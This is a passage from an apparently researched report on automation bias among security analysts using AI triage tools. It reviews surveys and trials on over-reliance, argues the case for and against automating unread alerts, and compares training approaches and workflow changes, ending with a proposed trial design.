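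Another engineer hoped that better models would solve the problem, since over-reliance does no harm if errors never occur. Unless models become perfect, though, the outcome depends on how analysts respond to the improvement. Suppose 4% of a tool's outputs are wrong and analysts catch 80% of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 0.8% of outputs. If a better model halves the error rate to 2%, but analysts relax and catch only 60% of the errors, 0.8% of outputs still contain uncaught errors.

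Most participants also wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final decision to a person. This makes sense when a missed attack is much more harmful than a false alarm, but it also gives staff more false alarms to check. One manager complained that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

### Fully human, fully automated or mixed

Human review usually means that an analyst approves what an AI system proposes. Analysts may dislike this arrangement. Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), asking how people and automation should divide the work at two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred entirely human or fully automated handling to anything in between. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that analysts are more likely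 to accept it.

Thurner's participants seem to disagree, since most clearly preferred assistance to automation. Part of the difference may be that they were judging language models, which they considered unreliable, while "automation" can also include a fixed script that does the same thing every time. People can also want some tasks fully automated and others done entirely by hand, which gives a mixture across the whole job. An analyst might want routine phishing closed automatically but insist on investigating a suspected intruder by hand.

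In practice, mixed arrangements are common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a security startup. In 47% of teams, people carry out or approve the AI agents' actions, and in another 23% the agents act within set limits. The other 30% give their agents high or full autonomy. These results and Tilbury and Flowerday's can both be right, because the leaders described how their teams work and the analysts described what they would like. If so, many analysts may be working in the arrangement they like least.

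A stated preference helps a manager predict which tools staff will welcome, avoid or work around, but it doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks. Analysts who find approving AI verdicts tedious might still catch errors that full automation would let through. The tedium might also lead them to approve verdicts without reading them, which would make the human check of little use. The survey didn't measure performance, so it can't show which of these happens.

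Some analysts avoid AI tools altogether. Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 people at a large international financial organisation and found a gap between the AI tools available and those that staff used. They attribute the gap mainly to staff resistance and the way the organisation worked, including mistrust of AI, poor ways of giving feedback and worries about job security. Oliver Rochford, who wrote a report with Anton Chuvakin that Help Net Security covered, regards it as a warning sign when people blame low adoption on users' psychology, because many products are not ready. Without measurements of a tool's accuracy, an outsider can't tell whether staff who avoid it are under-relying on it or judging it correctly.

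Only 19% of Boughton and Reid's respondents reported high trust in AI recommendations. One said they don't act on a flag if they can't see the reason for it. This rule may protect against some false alarms, but it also means dismissing correct warnings that the tool explains badly.

### Confidence in spotting errors

Swimlane, which sells AI automation to security teams, polled 500 security professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that use AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 92% were confident they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Bono's phishing trial, however, 46% of the analysts shown a wrong "not malicious" verdict accepted it.

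These percentages are not directly comparable. Swimlane counted people who believed they had an ability, while Bono counted failures to catch one particular error. An analyst who catches half of all wrong verdicts could honestly say they can identify one. The trial's scoring also gave Bono's analysts good reason to accept many "not malicious" verdicts. Swimlane's respondents included leaders, who may rarely triage alerts themselves.

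Experience can also make people overconfident, because they remember the errors they caught and don't know about the ones they missed. An analyst who catches 60 of 100 wrong outputs will remember those 60 and may never learn about the other 40. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that human review works, even if every respondent answered honestly.

In Bromiley's SANS survey, two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks*, 2026). The true share of people misled is probably higher, because some will never have discovered the mistake. A high count might come from a poor tool, heavy use or an analyst who checks unusually well. If Swimlane had polled the same people, at least 58% would have been both confident of spotting errors and aware that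 AI had recently misled them.

The SANS respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats or prioritise software flaws, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert was a real attack. Bromiley considers this a sensible distinction between structured problems and those that depend on context. The tests of models alone only partly support him, because rating a flaw seems structured but often depends on context the model doesn't have.

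Answers also vary with seniority. In a separate poll of 500 decision-makers, Swimlane (2026) found that top executives were three times as likely as managers to say AI was working as expected. Executives may see cost and speed figures while managers deal with the errors, or the two groups may have expected different things. Averaging their answers together can give a result that doesn't reflect either group's experience.

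### The case for automating anyway

Managers who favour automation compare AI with current practice, in which many alerts get no response. The CISOs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that the volume of alerts makes automation essential. The one who already uses a language model on impossible-travel alerts works for a company with more than 150,000 employees. An analyst applied the same reasoning to attack response, arguing that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The argument for automatic action is strongest where a mistake is easy to reverse, as with a user account, but another manager pointed out that isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner disrupts the business.

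Surveys suggest that many alerts go uninvestigated. Fuchs cites a SANS finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) describes a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, in which organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Forty percent said their organisations had turned off detection rules or considered doing so because they lacked the staff to investigate the resulting alerts.

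The exact figures are unreliable. In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, a survey by Dropzone AI puts the share of alerts never investigated or validated at 55%, nearly twice Prophet's figure. Both companies sell AI systems that investigate alerts, and they may define "investigated" differently. Prophet's respondents said an average investigation takes about 75 minutes. At that rate, a SOC that investigated 72% of 500 daily alerts would need 450 hours of work a day, or about 56 eight-hour shifts. At large SOCs, many of the "investigated" alerts may therefore have received only a quick look. The 60% figure doesn't show how many incidents each organisation had, or whether an investigation would have prevented them.

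Even so, an AI system that makes many mistakes can be better than leaving alerts unread. Let u be the share of attacks that are among the unread alerts, and m the share of those attacks that the AI system would miss. Let d be the increase in analysts' miss rate on the alerts they already read, caused by over-reliance. If analysts act on every attack the AI system finds among the unread alerts, the SOC catches more attacks overall whenever

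u × (1 − m) > (1 − u) × d

If 28% of attacks are among the unread alerts and the AI system misses 40% of them, it would still catch about 17% of all attacks that would otherwise go unread. The SOC would be worse off only if analysts' miss rate on the other alerts rose by more than 23 percentage points, so the managers have a strong case.

But analysts usually leave the least suspicious alerts unread, and these may contain far fewer attacks. If they contain 5% of the attacks, the AI system recovers 3% of the total, and a rise of just over three points in the analysts' miss rate cancels the gain. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many attacks are among the alerts nobody reads. A SOC can estimate this roughly by counting how many of its past incidents triggered an alert that nobody opened.

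Managers can also avoid much of the trade-off by using the AI system only on alerts that analysts would otherwise leave unread. Analysts would still judge the rest without an AI verdict, so over-reliance could not raise their miss rate there. They would have to spend time on the system's flags, though, and false ones could delay work on more serious alerts. Managers would also have to resist extending the system to the whole queue as soon as it seemed to work. Several of Thurner's participants described strong pressure from competitors to adopt AI quickly, which makes it harder to hold back.

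## Whether training reduces over-reliance

Practitioners suggested awareness training to Thurner and colleagues as one safeguard. Managers can buy it without changing the tool or the workflow, which makes it an attractive answer to over-reliance. But no published experiment appears to have trained security analysts and then measured how often they accepted wrong AI outputs, so the evidence for training has to come from studies of students, physicians and military cadets.

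*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which describes a SOC assistant called CyberAlly, stresses training and onboarding but does not compare trained and untrained analysts, so it offers no evidence that training reduces over-reliance. Its passage headed "Effective Training is Essential" is about training the model. The paper also reports that analysts at first checked every suggestion by hand, then intervened only when necessary once CyberAlly had proved accurate, a habit that staff training would have to counteract.

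### Four kinds of training

Training on AI errors can take at least four forms, and each would work differently:

- A warning explains what automation bias is. Analysts may then notice when they are accepting a verdict out of habit, provided that they remember the warning at the time.
- Error rates tell analysts how often the tool is wrong, so they can judge how much other evidence they need before overruling it.
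- Practice with failures lets analysts accept a wrong verdict where it does no harm and then shows them what they missed. People may remember their own mistake better than a description of somebody else's.
- A drilled procedure makes analysts look at the same evidence every time, so they can find an error without first suspecting one.

A commercial course may include all four, so even if it works, the buyer won't know which part to keep when the course has to be shortened to half a day.

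### Warning people about automation bias

The best test of a warning comes from aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, some alone and some in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch an error by glancing at them.

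The crews received one of three sets of instructions:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| "You can check the aid" | 3.84 |
| "You must check the aid" | 3.31 |
| "You must check the aid", plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Crews taught about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than crews given the ordinary training, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction didn't reduce either kind of error.

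Skitka reports that the explanation of automation bias also worked significantly better than the plain order to check, but the published figures don't seem to support this. With 32 crews per group, the averages and their spread are enough to separate the third group, which received the explanation, from the first, but not from the second, which received only the order. Since the third group received the order too, the explanation may have added little. The test took place in the same session as the training, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a week.

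Longer training doesn't fully prevent over-reliance either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed patients with optional help from GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. One group received error-free suggestions on six fictitious cases, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

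Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The gap between the groups also combines two effects. Some physicians may have followed bad advice, but the second group also lost the benefit of good advice on the cases with errors. A third group working without AI would have separated these effects.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate". A short explanation that removed a third of such errors would still be worth giving to analysts, but a SOC could not rely on it as the only safeguard.

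### Telling people how often the tool is wrong

The analysts in Bono's phishing trial knew that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, but 46% of them still accepted the wrong one. This only suggests that knowing the error rate isn't enough, because Bono told everyone who saw verdicts how accurate they were, and the figure might have been higher or lower without that information.

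Telling people a tool's true error rate can raise their trust in it if they underestimate the tool. In another of Skitka's experiments, the aid gave a correct instruction 94% of the time, but students who used it put the figure at about 82% on average. The true figure would have given most of them a reason to trust the aid more. Even with their low opinion of it, they followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions. Doubting a tool in general seems to be different from checking a particular instruction.

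Separate error rates for different kinds of alert would be more useful than a single accuracy figure. Suppose an AI tool clears 1,000 e-mails and is wrong about 50 of them, 41 among 100 supplier invoices and nine among the other 900 e-mails. An analyst who knows only that the tool is 95% accurate has no reason to treat invoices differently, but one who knows both rates can check the 100 invoices and so review 41 of the 50 errors. Few SOCs have such figures, so someone would first have to measure them.

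*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tests a related idea. According to its sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention states the model's baseline accuracy and adds a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. Because the trial combines the two, it can't isolate the effect of stating the accuracy.

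### Letting people meet failures in practice

People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from being warned that failures happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During practice, half of them also encountered two faults that the aid missed, while the other half used an aid that made no errors.

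The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Aid's error | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault: student also missed it | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed fault: student also missed it | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis: student followed it | about 74% | about 74% |

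The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. By the second missed fault, the students who had only heard a warning had caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from one real failure.

Analysts rarely learn that lesson from their daily work. In the simulation, an undetected fault soon pushed the cabin's readings far outside their normal range, but an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never hear about it again. Practice with failures is therefore more valuable in a SOC than in a control room, where operators often see the effects of their mistakes.

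The training also made students more careful only about the kind of error they had experienced. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely when no alarm sounded, but they followed the wrong diagnosis as often as everyone else. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who experienced wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely between alarms. A SOC that trains analysts on wrong phishing verdicts therefore can't assume that they will notice a server missing from an AI-written report. The training would have to include each kind of error the tool makes.

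Checking more doesn't always lead to the right answer. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had previously looked at an average of 89% of the readings needed to check the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to refute it. Some analysts will similarly open the right log and misread it, perhaps because the AI's verdict has shaped what they expect to see. They need practice interpreting evidence as well as a reminder to look at it.

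The practice took three 20-minute units, after a four-hour session on finding faults by hand. A security team can spare an hour per analyst. Writing realistic failures for the practice would probably take longer than that, but the team could reuse them.

### Drilling a procedure

The most relevant evidence on procedures comes from a commercial SOC. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step procedure. The analyst decides whether the alert matters for this customer, looks for related alerts, finds out how the internal machine normally behaves, and then examines the evidence of an attack, including any sign that it succeeded. In an earlier evaluation, following these steps raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. An analyst who is right 60% of the time would improve to 80%, because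 the odds would rise from 1.5 to 4.

These figures measure the quality of investigations, not resistance to wrong AI verdicts. There is still good reason to expect a procedure to give some protection, because it sets the same minimum of checks for every alert. Analysts told only to "check the aid" must decide what to check and when to stop, and a verdict that looks right encourages them to stop early. The protection disappears if analysts have the AI tool carry out the four steps and then read its summary.

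Analysts may also know a procedure but not follow it. Kersten and colleagues watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations. The SOC had given its recruits two weeks of training, including eight theory sessions and practice with feedback from a senior colleague. About three months into the job, the analysts still often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence.

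The researchers then built the procedure into the software the analysts used. Four other analysts carried out 36 investigations, and the tool helped them collect more of the relevant information on serious alerts in fewer actions. This result is promising but preliminary, because the study had few participants and measured the evidence they gathered, not whether their verdicts were correct. It suggests that a SOC should show analysts the next step on screen instead of relying on them to remember it from a course.

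### West Point cadets and the public

A recent comparison seems to show a large benefit from AI training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

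Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials where it was wrong, the statistically adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the difference, although they say they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. West Point selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in their careers. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, when far fewer people had experience with AI tools.

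Cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is only a rough measure of skill. Their index of AI knowledge and experience didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation.

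Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures may not show whether the cadets' caution led them to reject more good advice, because people were counted as following advice only if they switched their answer. The number of trials also suggests that the analysis included nearly every easier trial with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" were probably cases where the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

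### Whether results from students apply to analysts

Most of the controlled evidence on training comes from students who had just learned an unfamiliar task. Experienced analysts know much more about the evidence behind a verdict and may notice when the two conflict. But the students had gauges that were always right, while analysts have no such instrument and may have seen months of correct verdicts before the first wrong one. It is therefore unclear whether a warning would help analysts more or less than it helped the students.

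Studies of experts in other fields don't settle whether training reduces over-reliance. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct earlier estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. More experienced participants depended less on the AI.

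The 7% isn't comparable with the 46% in Bono's trial. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which the expert had been right without help, whereas Bono's figure includes analysts who would have missed the attack anyway. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI and found disagreement about whether subject experts show automation bias at all. They attribute this partly to studies that describe their tasks poorly or don't test the intended users.

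Bono's participants were professional security analysts, so expertise doesn't remove over-reliance in phishing triage. Only a trial with professionals can show whether they respond to training as students do.

### Changing the work instead

Training is meant to change how analysts use a tool while the tool stays the same. A SOC can also change the order of the work, the checks on it or the on-screen controls.

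One option is to have analysts decide before they see the AI system's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. Everyone in the West Point comparison also answered before seeing the advice, yet some still changed a right answer to a wrong one.

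The benefit is less clear for written work. In Ashktorab and colleagues' own experiment, 34 people each did eight tasks writing customer support answers with a language model's help. Some had to write their own answer or read the source document before using the model's text. These steps improved the writing overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from the model's invented statements. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's answer underneath, even when the two conflicted. An analyst who did the same could file an incident report that gives two incompatible causes.

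A second option is to plant errors in AI advice and check whether analysts notice them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) argues for such exercises but doesn't test them. In a SOC, a supervisor could attach a wrong "benign" verdict to a staged attack and see whether the analyst closes the alert. Kersten and colleagues showed that the staging is feasible by replaying network traffic from ten attacks, with altered times and addresses, into a working SOC's sensors.

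Planted errors would measure over-reliance directly, because the supervisor knows the verdict is wrong. They might also reduce it if analysts hear the result the same day, since the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment improved sharply after one failure. The main danger is planting too many, because analysts who see a false "benign" every hour may learn to distrust a tool whose real errors are much rarer.

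Rechecking a sample of closed alerts can catch errors that nobody thought to plant. It finds few missed attacks when attacks are very rare, but the reviewer can also look for poor investigations, such as an alert closed before anyone searched the relevant log. The reviewer should not see the original verdict. As with planted errors, rechecking is most useful when the analyst learns the result.

A SOC can also make errors easier to correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many tools create this imbalance. If an analyst can accept a verdict with one click but must write a justification to overrule it, the analyst has an incentive to accept it, especially late in a shift. The tool's designer could ask for a short reason in both cases or in neither.

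The costs vary widely. The following estimates are for an invented SOC whose analysts review 500 alerts a day:

| Change | Assumption | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the verdict | Half a minute more per alert | 4 hours |
| Wait 15 seconds before answering | Applied to every alert | Up to 2 hours |
| Follow a full checking procedure | Two minutes more per alert | 17 hours |
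| Plant wrong verdicts | Five a day, 20 minutes each to prepare and review | 1.7 hours |
| Recheck closed alerts | Ten a day, 15 minutes each | 2.5 hours |
| Make overruling as easy as accepting | One change to the software | None |

The half-minute is roughly the difference in reading time between analysts who had verdicts and those who didn't in the phishing trial. The 15-second wait comes from *Adjust for Trust*, where people who received an additional explanation had to wait that long before their final decision. In practice, the wait would add less than two hours because analysts can read during it. The other timings are guesses, and a SOC should replace them with its own.

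The obvious first step is to make accepting the tool's output take as much effort as overruling it, because this change takes few resources and a large experiment supports the idea behind it. Following a full procedure for every alert would take the time of two more analysts, so a team could reserve it for systems where a missed attack would do the most harm and for the kinds of alert the tool has often misjudged.

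### Losing the practice that teaches the skill

Training has to build on an analyst's ability to recognise an attack, and AI may take away the work that develops that ability. Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by triaging hundreds of harmless alerts. If AI closes those alerts, juniors see fewer examples but still have to judge the difficult alerts that remain.

In the Swimlane poll that Infosecurity Magazine reports, 24% of analysts said AI had already limited their ability to build skills. Another 47% expected it to make the profession harder to enter, mostly by raising the requirements for entry-level jobs. Yet 88% said AI had improved their job satisfaction. Satisfaction hardly differed between people who thought AI was helping their skills and people who thought the opposite, so managers can't treat it as a sign that staff are still learning.

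The poll measures opinions, not skill. The 24% may have noticed a real decline, or they may have disliked a change in their duties. Others may have lost skills without noticing, because the tool now does the tasks that required them. To measure a decline, a SOC would have to test the same analysts on comparable alerts without AI, once before introducing the tool and again several months later, and compare their results with those of a similar group that doesn't use it.

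Some indirect evidence supports the concern. If recent practice explains why the least experienced analysts in Bono's trial found more of the malicious e-mails, they could lose that advantage when an agent takes over the phishing queue. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, more experienced pathologists relied less on AI, although people who stay in a profession for decades may differ from newcomers in other ways.

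Routine triage is a slow way to learn about attacks. At a base rate of 0.01%, an analyst who reviews 100 alerts a day will see about one real attack every 100 working days, and may not recognise it. A one-hour exercise with 25 past alerts, five of them attacks, would provide more examples of attacks than a year of ordinary triage, and the analyst would learn the right answers immediately. Many analysts also don't want the routine work back. In a 2025 Abnormal AI report cited by Infosecurity Magazine, 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers.

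A weekly hour of practice without AI would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week, which seems reasonable for keeping the skill. The SOC could also use the scores to see whether its analysts were losing it. The exercise should include many ordinary alerts, because an analyst who practises only on attacks may forget how strange harmless activity can look.

### A trial that would answer the question

To find out which training works, researchers could randomly assign each of the four kinds separately to half the analysts. The four are hearing about automation bias, learning the tool's error rates, practising on its failures and drilling a checking procedure. Some analysts would receive all four and some none. Each kind would last 30 minutes, and analysts not assigned one would spend that time on ordinary practice with a tool that made no errors. Because every analyst would count in all four comparisons,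 the trial would need far fewer people than one with a separate group for each kind of training.

Each analyst would afterwards judge 240 alerts with the tool's verdicts on the screen:

| | Tool's verdict: "malicious" | Tool's verdict: "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 24 | 6 |
| Harmless | 6 | 204 |

The 12 errors should come from a real tool and keep its original explanations. Half should resemble the failures that analysts met during practice and half should be of a new kind, because the lesson in Bahner and colleagues' experiment didn't transfer. About 50 other analysts would judge the same alerts without seeing the tool's verdicts. If most of them also missed an attack, the researchers couldn't attribute the miss to over-reliance.

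The main outcome would be the share of wrong "benign" verdicts that analysts accept, but the researchers would also need to count the correct verdicts that analysts overrule. If training lowered acceptance of wrong "benign" verdicts from 46% to 30% but raised the share of correct ones that analysts overrule from 14% to 20%, each analyst would catch about one more attack and raise about 12 more false alarms. This would reduce total harm only if a missed attack does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. Recording how long analysts spend on each alert and which evidence they open would help show why a kind of training worked or failed.

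About 170 analysts should be enough, roughly the number Bono recruited. The earlier estimate of about 140 people per group assumed that each person would see one wrong verdict. Showing each person six provides perhaps as much information as three independent verdicts, since some people accept nearly everything, so the estimate drops to about 47 per group. Allowing for four comparisons and for a fifth of the analysts leaving before the end brings the total to about 170. This assumes that the four kinds of training don't greatly change one another's effects. At two minutes per alert, the training and first test would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly one person's working year, including time for the analysts who work without verdicts.

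The researchers should test everyone again three months later, because the training is of little use to a SOC if its effect fades within a day. By then, the analysts would have seen thousands more verdicts, most of them right. This second test should run during ordinary shifts, with 12 new planted errors spread over a month. The analysts would have agreed to this at the start but wouldn't know which alerts were planted, and a supervisor would reveal each one before anyone acted on it. If practice with failures helped on the first day but not after three months, the SOC would need to repeat it. If only the drilled procedure still helped, the SOC would do better to spend the money on building that procedure into the tool.
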